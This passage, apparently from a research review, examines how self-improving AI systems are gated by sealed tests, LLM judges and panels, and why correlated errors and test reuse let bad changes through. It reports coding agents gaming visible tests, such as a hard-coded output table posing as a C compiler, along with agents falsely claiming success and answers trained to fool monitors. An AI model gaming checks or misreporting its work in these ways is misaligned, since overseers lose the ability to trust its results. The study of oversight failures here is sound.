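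Guo and colleagues compared six conditions on Breakout. One had no gate, one allowed only changes that made the model's tests stricter, and one required each candidate to beat a trivial program. A fourth, the own-test gate, used the model's tests to decide whether to accept a candidate and restored the earlier version after a rejection. The last two used the sealed gate, with its numerical scores either hidden from the model or revealed to it. The table gives average true performance over three runs.

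| Model | No gate | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial program | Own-test gate | Sealed gate | Sealed gate, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
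| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The sealed gate did better than no gate for all six models, but each of the two restrictions on the model's own tests did worse than no gate for four of the six. A model can satisfy these restrictions by testing the wrong situations more strictly, or by beating a very weak opponent, while its program loses skills it already had.

Revealing the scores lowered the average for five models and left the sixth unchanged. Doubao's fell the most, from 35.1 to 12.7, but its three runs with hidden scores spanned 52 points, so one very good run may account for much of that difference. Even with the scores revealed, five of the six models did better with the gate than without it.

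### Independence or rollback?

The sealed gate combines an independent test with a rule for restoring the previous version. The Breakout results do not show which matters more, partly because the number of proposals differed across conditions. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller pilot with four models, in which every condition had the same number of proposals.

| Average over four models | No gate | Own-test gate | Sealed gate |
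|---|---|---|---|
| Final true performance | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Loss from best version to final version | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rejected candidates | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

The sealed gate scored 7.7 points higher than no gate, but the own-test gate achieved 6.2 of those points without any independent test. The best version in each run was about equally good in all three conditions, but without a gate the models later overwrote it. Most of the benefit in the pilot therefore came from keeping an earlier version, and only about a fifth came from the independence of the test. For DeepSeek, the own-test gate did slightly better than the sealed one (16.4 against 16.2).

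The larger experiment had the opposite result. The five models that finished averaged 9.6 with the own-test gate, no better than the 9.8 with no gate, and 21.6 with the sealed gate. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with the own-test gate in that experiment but 19.9 in the pilot. The pilot is the fairer comparison because it holds the amount of search constant, but a discrepancy this large leaves the value of an independent test uncertain.

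Guo and colleagues also compared the sealed gate with no gate in 12 combinations of models and other games. The gate improved the final score in nine, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one. In both ties, the Pong program lost every point with or without the gate, which can only preserve a good program after the system has written one.

### When the sealed score is wrong

In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the sealed gate accepted a candidate that raised the sealed score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered true performance from 17.6 to 13.8. The hidden instances were only a sample, and the worse program scored higher on them.

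The gate never corrected the mistake. It rejected all 19 later candidates, whose sealed scores ranged from 5.7 to 8.0, and each time restored the version that scored 13.8. It could not return to the better program because it only restores the last accepted version. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would have kept that program, but the overseers would still have needed a more accurate test to know which version to restore.

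A larger sealed test reduces sampling error, but the sealed tests used in practice can be very small. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for improving agents that hides some test cases and reports only the overall pass rate on them. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The paper presents this as its only defensible evidence of general improvement, but the gain on the hidden set amounts to just two cases. The other hidden sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

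A system's average score can also rise while it loses abilities. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit their own written instructions and keep any edit that raises their average score on held-out tasks. In the worst setting, accepted edits broke 42.8% of the tasks the agent could already solve. *SAGE* proposes comparing the old and new versions task by task, and accepting an edit only if its wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain. Eight wins and no losses would be enough, but five wins and three losses would not. This method lowered the rate of broken tasks in 19 of 20 settings and gave the highest final score in all 20. SEAL compares averages, so it could miss the same kind of loss.

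### Larger programs, larger gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests miss as programming tasks get longer. Coding agents were given 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features without adding requirements. In the database task, for example, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one might also group the results and filter the groups.

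The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

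In one run on the C compiler task, the agent used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the visible test programs, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A gate that used the hidden tests would have chosen the real compiler.

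Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but it also includes unintentional failures to build something difficult. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

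An earlier version of the study examined how the problem grows over many steps. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured only the speed of the small program, while the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained with it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points, and after 100 steps the gap was 57.8 points. Some of this gap may have an ordinary engineering cause, since speeding up one component often does little for the whole.

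SpecBench used its hidden tests only for measurement, not to accept or reject versions during the search. It shows how many faults visible tests can miss, but not how many would be stopped over repeated rounds if each version had to pass a test that the system could not see or edit.

### Hidden tests with the same omissions

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that hidden tests did little to help them detect cheating by coding agents. For each problem, they withheld a random 30% of the existing tests, up to ten. On 145 clearly specified problems, Claude Code wrote three programs that passed all the visible and hidden tests with shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general. A few legitimate programs failed one hidden test. However, the hidden tests did catch the crudest form of cheating, since no program with hard-coded answers passed all of them.

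These hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they were likely to leave out the same situations. SpecBench's hidden tests were a different kind of test, which is probably why they revealed so much more.

The same problem affected a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. In almost all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that called a function with too many arguments. The standard suite checked only valid programs, so it would have missed this fault even if the model had been unable to see or edit it.

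Agents may also change their behaviour when they know that a hidden test exists. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote software to find and separate passages in recordings of Quran recitation. One paragraph telling them about a held-out test ended literal memorisation of the visible answers. The agents' programs still differed in how well they handled rare events, and the paper concludes that disclosing the test "relocates" the divergence. This would still reduce *U* if failures on rare events did not increase.

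### From Breakout to other systems

The best programs in the SEAL experiments averaged only 35.1, far below what is possible. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) reports that a coding agent wrote a Breakout program that reached the maximum score of 864. The conditions differed, and Weng's agent had much richer feedback, including real game scores and video replays. The SEAL results therefore come from weak programs written with poor feedback, and a sealed gate may add more or less when the proposer is better informed.

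A system can get detailed feedback from sources other than the test that decides whether to accept its changes. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes research agents that train models on visible data while an outside program scores the candidates on a hidden set. A second hidden set is used only to choose the final version.

Evidence on test quality is similarly limited. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports that a tool-using agent selected worse changes when its checks were weaker, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 20 tasks.

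In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) applied a hidden check to a model that edits its own weights. The agent, which performed household tasks in a text simulation, tried each edit on practice tasks and kept it only if the improvement also appeared on tasks reserved for a final check. In one session, the agent completed more tasks in its own small tests but not in the reserved set, so it withdrew the edit. Only one edit survived four sessions. On separate test tasks, that edit raised the completion rate from 41.6% to 45.2%.

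All of these systems had an easily computed and fairly accurate score for what the researchers wanted. Overseers often have no such score for security. If a test counted only completed tasks, it would have favoured the Hyperagents instruction to skip certificate checks, even if the system could not see or edit the test.

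## Does a second AI model notice what the first one misses?

When overseers have no computed score for a proposed change, they often have a second language model read the change and decide whether to accept it. This judge can miss a harmful change because nothing in the files reveals the harm. It can also overlook a visible fault, perhaps the same one the first model overlooked.

### One agent under three evaluators

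In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had a language-model agent edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator stood in for the visitors and calculated the chance of a signup from four features: whether the landing page had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach, and the list of features was hidden from the agent.

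One of three evaluators decided which changes took effect:

- The self-report gate accepted any change that the agent described as an improvement.
- A transcript judge, which was a stronger model than the agent, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions can reduce signups.
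- An outcome evaluator accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

Each evaluator had three runs of six rounds, for a total of 18 proposed changes. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted without a real gain | Real improvements rejected | Average final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
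| Transcript judge | 9 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| Outcome evaluator | 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The website started at an average of 33.3 signups, so all three groups of runs ended higher. The judge was better than no judge, since it blocked six of the ten changes that brought no gain. But 44% of the changes it accepted lowered signups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. In one round it approved a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23.

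The outcome evaluator had a perfect record because it consulted the same simulator that Park and Choi used to score every evaluator. Real signups arrive late and vary by chance, so an outcome evaluator for a real website would make errors too.

### When the answer is in the files

Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a goal that anyone could check by reading the files. The website needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. This time, the same judge accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected every change that did not. The self-report gate did as badly as before, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

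The judge therefore failed on the first task mainly because it lacked information, rather than through carelessness. It could work out the size of a page from the files, but not how strongly visitors would react to that size. An earlier run of the second task supports this explanation. A technical limit had cut off part of the judge's input, and 17% of its acceptances were wrong. The errors disappeared once the judge received the full files, the edits and its past verdicts.

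This was a small pilot with one agent model, one judge model and a synthetic outcome. The simulator's settings determined how often an attractive change would backfire, so the 44% is weak evidence about other websites. Park and Choi defend the general pattern by citing research on online experiments, where by some reports about two-thirds of ideas that experts find plausible fail to improve the measured result.

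One of the judge's three false rejections was arguably correct. The agent had removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, which raised simulated signups by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, and Park and Choi concede that this reason was sound. An evaluator that counted only signups would accept the change. The judge had no access to outcomes, but it considered whether the accounts would be verified, which the signup count did not measure.

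### Faults that both evaluators miss

Even when the evidence is in the files, a second evaluator helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose that two evaluators each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1% of all faults. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the miss rate of each evaluator and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Both evaluators now miss 5.5% of faults, more than five times as many as with independent errors. The second evaluator catches 90% of the first one's misses in the independent case, but only 45% in the correlated case, although its own accuracy is the same in both.

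Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software more reliable is to have separate teams write the same program and take a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that programs written separately fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from a single specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

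### How similar are the mistakes of language models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

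Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the test itself, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would cause good models to be marked wrong on the same question.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, marking other models' answers as right if they matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A gate built this way would produce both false acceptances and false rejections, with the false rejections falling mainly on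 proposers that had become better than their judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated similarity from accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond this level:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

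The expected agreement depends on how accurate the two models are, and the measure accounts for which wrong answers they favour and how confidently. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

Nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This held after the researchers controlled for the marked model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A judge from outside the proposer's family can show the same bias if it makes mistakes similar to the proposer's.

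Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They did not establish that similarity causes the favourable marks, because they did not make a model less similar to its judge while keeping it equally capable.

### Panels of judges

If one extra judge adds little, overseers might add several. The effective number of judges in a panel of *n* is

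*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is now the average correlation between the errors of any two judges. The result is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be equally stable. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent judges, and the first five models accounted for almost all of that. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 expected if they had erred independently. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On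 two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. But many of the items were chosen because people disagreed on them, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people did not choose.

Studies of other tasks have also found that different models' errors are strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is expected because a surprising event would mislead any forecaster, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

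Studies conflict on whether it helps to choose judges from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found almost no such difference among frontier models, the most capable available, when they chose the better of two responses. The correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. It reached 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91–93% accurate but erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

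The least correlated pairs in that experiment, with a correlation of only 0.07, combined a frontier model with a small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. But the small models were wrong on 34% of the response pairs, compared with 11% for the frontier models. At those average rates, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5.5% of response pairs and disagree on 11%, while a frontier judge and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% and disagree on 35%. The mixed pair leaves slightly fewer errors undetected but produces about three times as many disagreements, which something else has to settle.

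Dependence between judges can also make a gate's statistical test unreliable. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 response pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations produced a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation. On some other kinds of question, the two methods almost always agreed. The Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee requires every test to be valid, so a gate that counted each judge's vote as new data could break it.

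### Models that judge their own work

The easiest second evaluator to set up is another copy of the model that made the proposal. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models can recognise text they have written, and that the models better at recognising it also showed stronger self-preference, the tendency to favour their own text.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias on a task with objectively correct answers. Twelve models wrote programs and then judged whether each program would pass particular tests. The researchers ran the tests to get the correct answers, then calculated how often each judge marked a failed test as passed. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own programs as with those of unrelated models. That was the largest ratio.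 Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and several judges showed no clear bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its overall accuracy concealed its weakness in judging its own work.

Self-preference may be much weaker than early experiments suggested. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated experiments from four papers but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge still preferred the wrong answer, it could not have been favouring its own work. Such errors, which reflect uncertainty about the task, accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect.

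Much of what looks like favouritism may therefore be shared error. A model that misses a bug while writing a program is likely to miss it again in review. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remained after they controlled for task difficulty, but that control may not account for bugs that are hard for one model in particular. Hiding which model wrote the program might reduce favouritism, but it would not help a judge find a bug that it cannot recognise. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links failures shared by a judge and the model it judges to the judge's approval of wrong answers.

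Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on a separate set of instruction-following tasks but did not remove it.

### Evidence that judges can work

A judge model can also be the most effective check available. In the coding experiments where hidden tests added little, Gabor and colleagues gave a judge the problem and the agent's final program, and asked whether the program cheated. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. About half of the submissions came from Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5, so the GPT-5 judge could recognise cheating even when the agent used the same model.

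Those results come from only 12 confirmed cases among 308 submissions, and nobody checked every program that passed without an alarm. Including ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two of the 12. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. As on the website, the judge lacked the evidence it needed. It did not receive the tests, so a program written to satisfy the incorrect one could look like an honest mistake.

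Hard-coded answers are visible in a short program, so this kind of cheating is unusually easy to detect by reading the code. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger codebases, and cite earlier work in which judges were substantially worse at assessing repairs to existing software than solutions to contest problems. Judges can also fail when outcomes are checkable. In a 2026 study by L. Advani, cited by Park and Choi, agents claimed success after failing, and no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably detected the false claims.

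*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for using a different model. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, one model proposed answers and another decided which to accept. The study defined the gain as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all proposed answers that were correct. If 60% of proposed answers and 75% of accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

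Gains were largest when a model from another family checked the answers and smallest when a model checked its own. They shrank as the two models' answers became more similar. Stronger models were worse at catching their own errors but better at catching errors by models from other families. One possible reason they caught fewer of their own is that recent models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, which left little for a second pass to find. Mathematical and logical problems benefited most from checking, perhaps because recognising a wrong step is often easier than producing a right one.

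Lu and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, most of them well below the frontier. Their advice to use a model from another family may therefore be less useful for the strongest models, where Hossain and colleagues found that switching to another company's model made almost no difference.

### When a second model adds information

The limit on error rates that Guo and colleagues derived for a system's own tests also applies to a judge that reads only the files. A better judge can get closer to the limit, but only new evidence can change it. That evidence was visitors' behavior for the signup website and the test file for some of the cheating in code. Overseers choosing between a stronger judge and better access for their current one should first ask whether a careful person could find the fault from what the judge receives.

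If a person could notice the faults that the first model misses, the value of a second model depends on how many of them it catches. Its overall accuracy does not determine this, as the example with two 10% miss rates shows, and neither does which company made it. Overseers have to measure how often both models miss the same faults, using cases where they know the right answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples for this. The result applies only to the kinds of fault in that set, and only to judges that no proposer has yet trained against.

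Agreement between judges can leave overseers worse off if the judges are not independent. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Overseers who assumed independence would see no reason to check unanimous verdicts, even though about one in eleven would be wrong.

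## How do an evaluator's errors accumulate when it judges many changes?

A miss rate measured on trusted examples applies to a single verdict. A self-improving system may need hundreds of verdicts and builds on the changes that pass, so its overseers also need to know what share of accepted changes are bad. That share can be high even if the evaluator is rarely wrong.

### When real improvements are rare

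Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are real improvements and 990 are worthless. Its evaluator accepts 80% of the real improvements (8) and 5% of the worthless changes (about 50). Roughly 86% of the accepted changes are then worthless, even though the evaluator judged about 95% of the proposals correctly.

In general, let *r* be the share of proposals that are real improvements, with *α* and *β* again the gate's chances of a false rejection and a false acceptance. Then

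share of acceptances that are false = (1 − *r*)*β* / [(1 − *r*)*β* + *r*(1 − *α*)]

If half of the 1,000 proposals were real improvements, the same gate would accept 400 of them and 25 worthless changes, so only 6% of its acceptances would be false. Park and Choi's website agent came close to this share, with 8 of its 18 proposals raising signups. The share of proposals that are real improvements probably falls as a system uses up the easy ones, so a gate that worked well in early rounds can become unreliable even if its error rates stay the same.

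Worthless changes may be harmless, but if one in ten of them contained a hidden fault, the gate in the first example would accept about five faulty changes along with its eight improvements.

### Selection without intent

An evaluator's score combines true performance with some error. A gate that favours high scores therefore favours candidates that the evaluator overrates, whether or not the proposer knows about the errors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate the size of this effect when no proposal is better than the starting system.

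Their loop scores each candidate and accepts it if it beats the current version. The first candidate is accepted with probability 1/2, because it and the current version are equally good. The second is accepted only if it has the highest of three scores, which has probability 1/3, and so on. After *N* candidates, the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1), which is 2.9 for 25 candidates and 6.5 for 1,000.

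The score also rises, with an expected gain of about 2.5 standard deviations of the scoring error after 99 proposals. If one standard deviation is two percentage points, overseers would see a gain of about five points, while an unbiased test on new tasks would find no gain on average. This calculation assumes independent errors. Candidates tested on the same tasks share some of their errors, and if they shared all of them, the loop would accept nothing. Overseers can measure the effect in their own system by running the loop a second time with shuffled feedback.

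*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports the same effect in agents that edit their own harness. One gate in the study accepted any edit if the edited agent solved more tasks in a batch of 40 than the previous version. It accepted 36% of edits that did nothing.

### Reusing the same test

Many loops test every candidate on the same cases. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported results on tasks not used to select candidates. The figure was 45% in a random sample coded by people.

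Reuse adds a problem beyond repeated luck. Each verdict carries a little information about the test cases, and the proposer uses it to write the next candidate, so later candidates are no longer independent of the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to limit the damage by counting what the proposer could have learned. For a test of *m* cases, each scored between 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

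1. If nobody has used the test before, the chance that a candidate's score differs from its true performance by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*ε*²*m*). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result.
2. After *k* answers of "accept" or "reject", there are at most 2^*k* possible histories. Each history leads to a particular next candidate, which the proposer would have written without any other knowledge of the test.
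3. The chance that the score is misleading for at least one of these candidates is therefore at most 2^*k* × 2e^(−2*ε*²*m*).

Setting this chance equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the error bound:

*ε* = √[(*k* ln 2 + ln(2/*δ*)) / (2*m*)]

With 1,000 cases and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 0.04 before the evaluator gives any answers and about 0.09 after 20. The bound depends on the number of possible histories, so the kind of feedback matters as much as the number of rounds.

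| Feedback so far | Possible histories | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.04 |
| 20 verdicts | about 1 million | 0.09 |
| 100 verdicts, at most three of them "accept" | about 167,000 | 0.09 |
| 100 verdicts of any kind | 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.19 |
| 20 exact scores | 1,001²⁰ | 0.27 |

A gate that rarely accepts changes reveals little information, because its record of verdicts is nearly always a long run of rejections. An exact score reveals much more than an accept-or-reject verdict. This may be one reason revealing the sealed gate's scores lowered true performance for most models in Guo and colleagues' Breakout experiment.

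Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how much scores can reveal about hidden labels. In the machine learning competitions they considered, entrants submit lists of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard scores them on part of a hidden test set. Their attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list scores well above 50% on the leaderboard's cases but remains at chance on all the others. The false gain grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of cases behind the leaderboard. A self-improvement loop that keeps combining parts of its highest-scoring versions could do something similar by accident.

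Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. The worst error grows only with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, and in their simulations the attack gained very little.

These bounds describe the worst case, and overfitting can be much smaller in ordinary use. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition with 200 teams and found little overfitting, even with the usual leaderboard. They suggest that entrants who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. It is uncertain whether language-model proposers would use feedback in the same limited way, since they can make far more attempts and adapt to every answer.

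### Mistakes that do not average out

A larger test does nothing about a judge that consistently overrates a certain kind of answer, and selection moves the system towards that kind of answer. For an audit by a second evaluator, Chen and colleagues derive an identity about expected values:

audited gain − true gain = *λ* × (increase in the development judge's bias)

Here *λ* is how much the audit shares the bias of the judge used during development. At *λ* = 0 the audit is accurate on average, and at *λ* = 1 it has all of that judge's bias, even on tasks the system has never seen.

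Researchers studied this problem in ordinary language-model training before they studied it in self-improving systems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against a proxy reward model and tracked their scores from a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for true performance. They measured how far training had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

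*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The gold score rises at first, peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Past the peak, further training against the proxy makes the model worse.

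Larger language models showed about as much overoptimisation as smaller ones. Penalising a model for moving away from the original raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

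### More convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and judged them without an answer key. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou measured true accuracy on 1,319 other problems, using an answer key that played no part in training.

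The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had the model answer in a terse format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to use in training. The new wrong answers were not longer or more elaborate. Many were shorter and neatly presented but contained faulty arithmetic.

They also fooled judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

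| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Using the three-judge panel as the training signal did not help. The panel accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% before and 85% afterwards. Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative because the training rewards whatever the monitor misses.

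A control run supports the view that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

The gap cannot be larger than the model's error rate. When the model was allowed to reason, its accuracy before training was 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. In a second model family, Gemma, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. A self-improving system would be more exposed to this effect when working on problems near the limit of its ability than on problems it usually solves.

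The same pattern appeared when the judge only selected among programs, without any training. A smaller Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge chose among them. Using the judge's top choice of 16 instead of a single candidate raised the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points.

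In the mathematics experiment, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%, although the proposed answer was visible throughout. The model could already solve most of the problems, but a proposed answer swayed its judgment. In a separate experiment, Zhou used a stricter judge as the training signal. This judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

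This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and compare the proposed answer exactly with its own. On the programming problems, writing a solution first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points but increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. It is also unclear what a judge would write first when the proposal is a new logging system or revised instructions.

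### The cost of fewer false acceptances

Errors due to chance have more familiar remedies, starting with a stricter significance test. The next table shows the effect of such a test in the example of 1,000 proposals with 10 real improvements. It assumes that the improvements are equally large and that scoring errors are normally distributed.

| Worthless changes that pass | Test size | Real improvements accepted | Worthless changes accepted | False share |
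|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Original | 8.0 | 49.5 | 86% |
| 0.5% | Original | 4.6 | 5.0 | 52% |
| 0.1% | Original | 2.7 | 1.0 | 27% |
| 0.1% | Four times as large | 9.7 | 1.0 | 9% |

Making the gate stricter without enlarging the test removes most of the false acceptances, but also about two-thirds of the real improvements that the gate used to accept. A larger test recovers those improvements but takes four times the resources. With batches of 40 tasks, So and colleagues observed a similar loss. When an edit truly raised the success rate by 7.5 points, a significance test at the 5% level accepted it in only 8% of decisions, while the gate that accepted any higher score did so in 96%.

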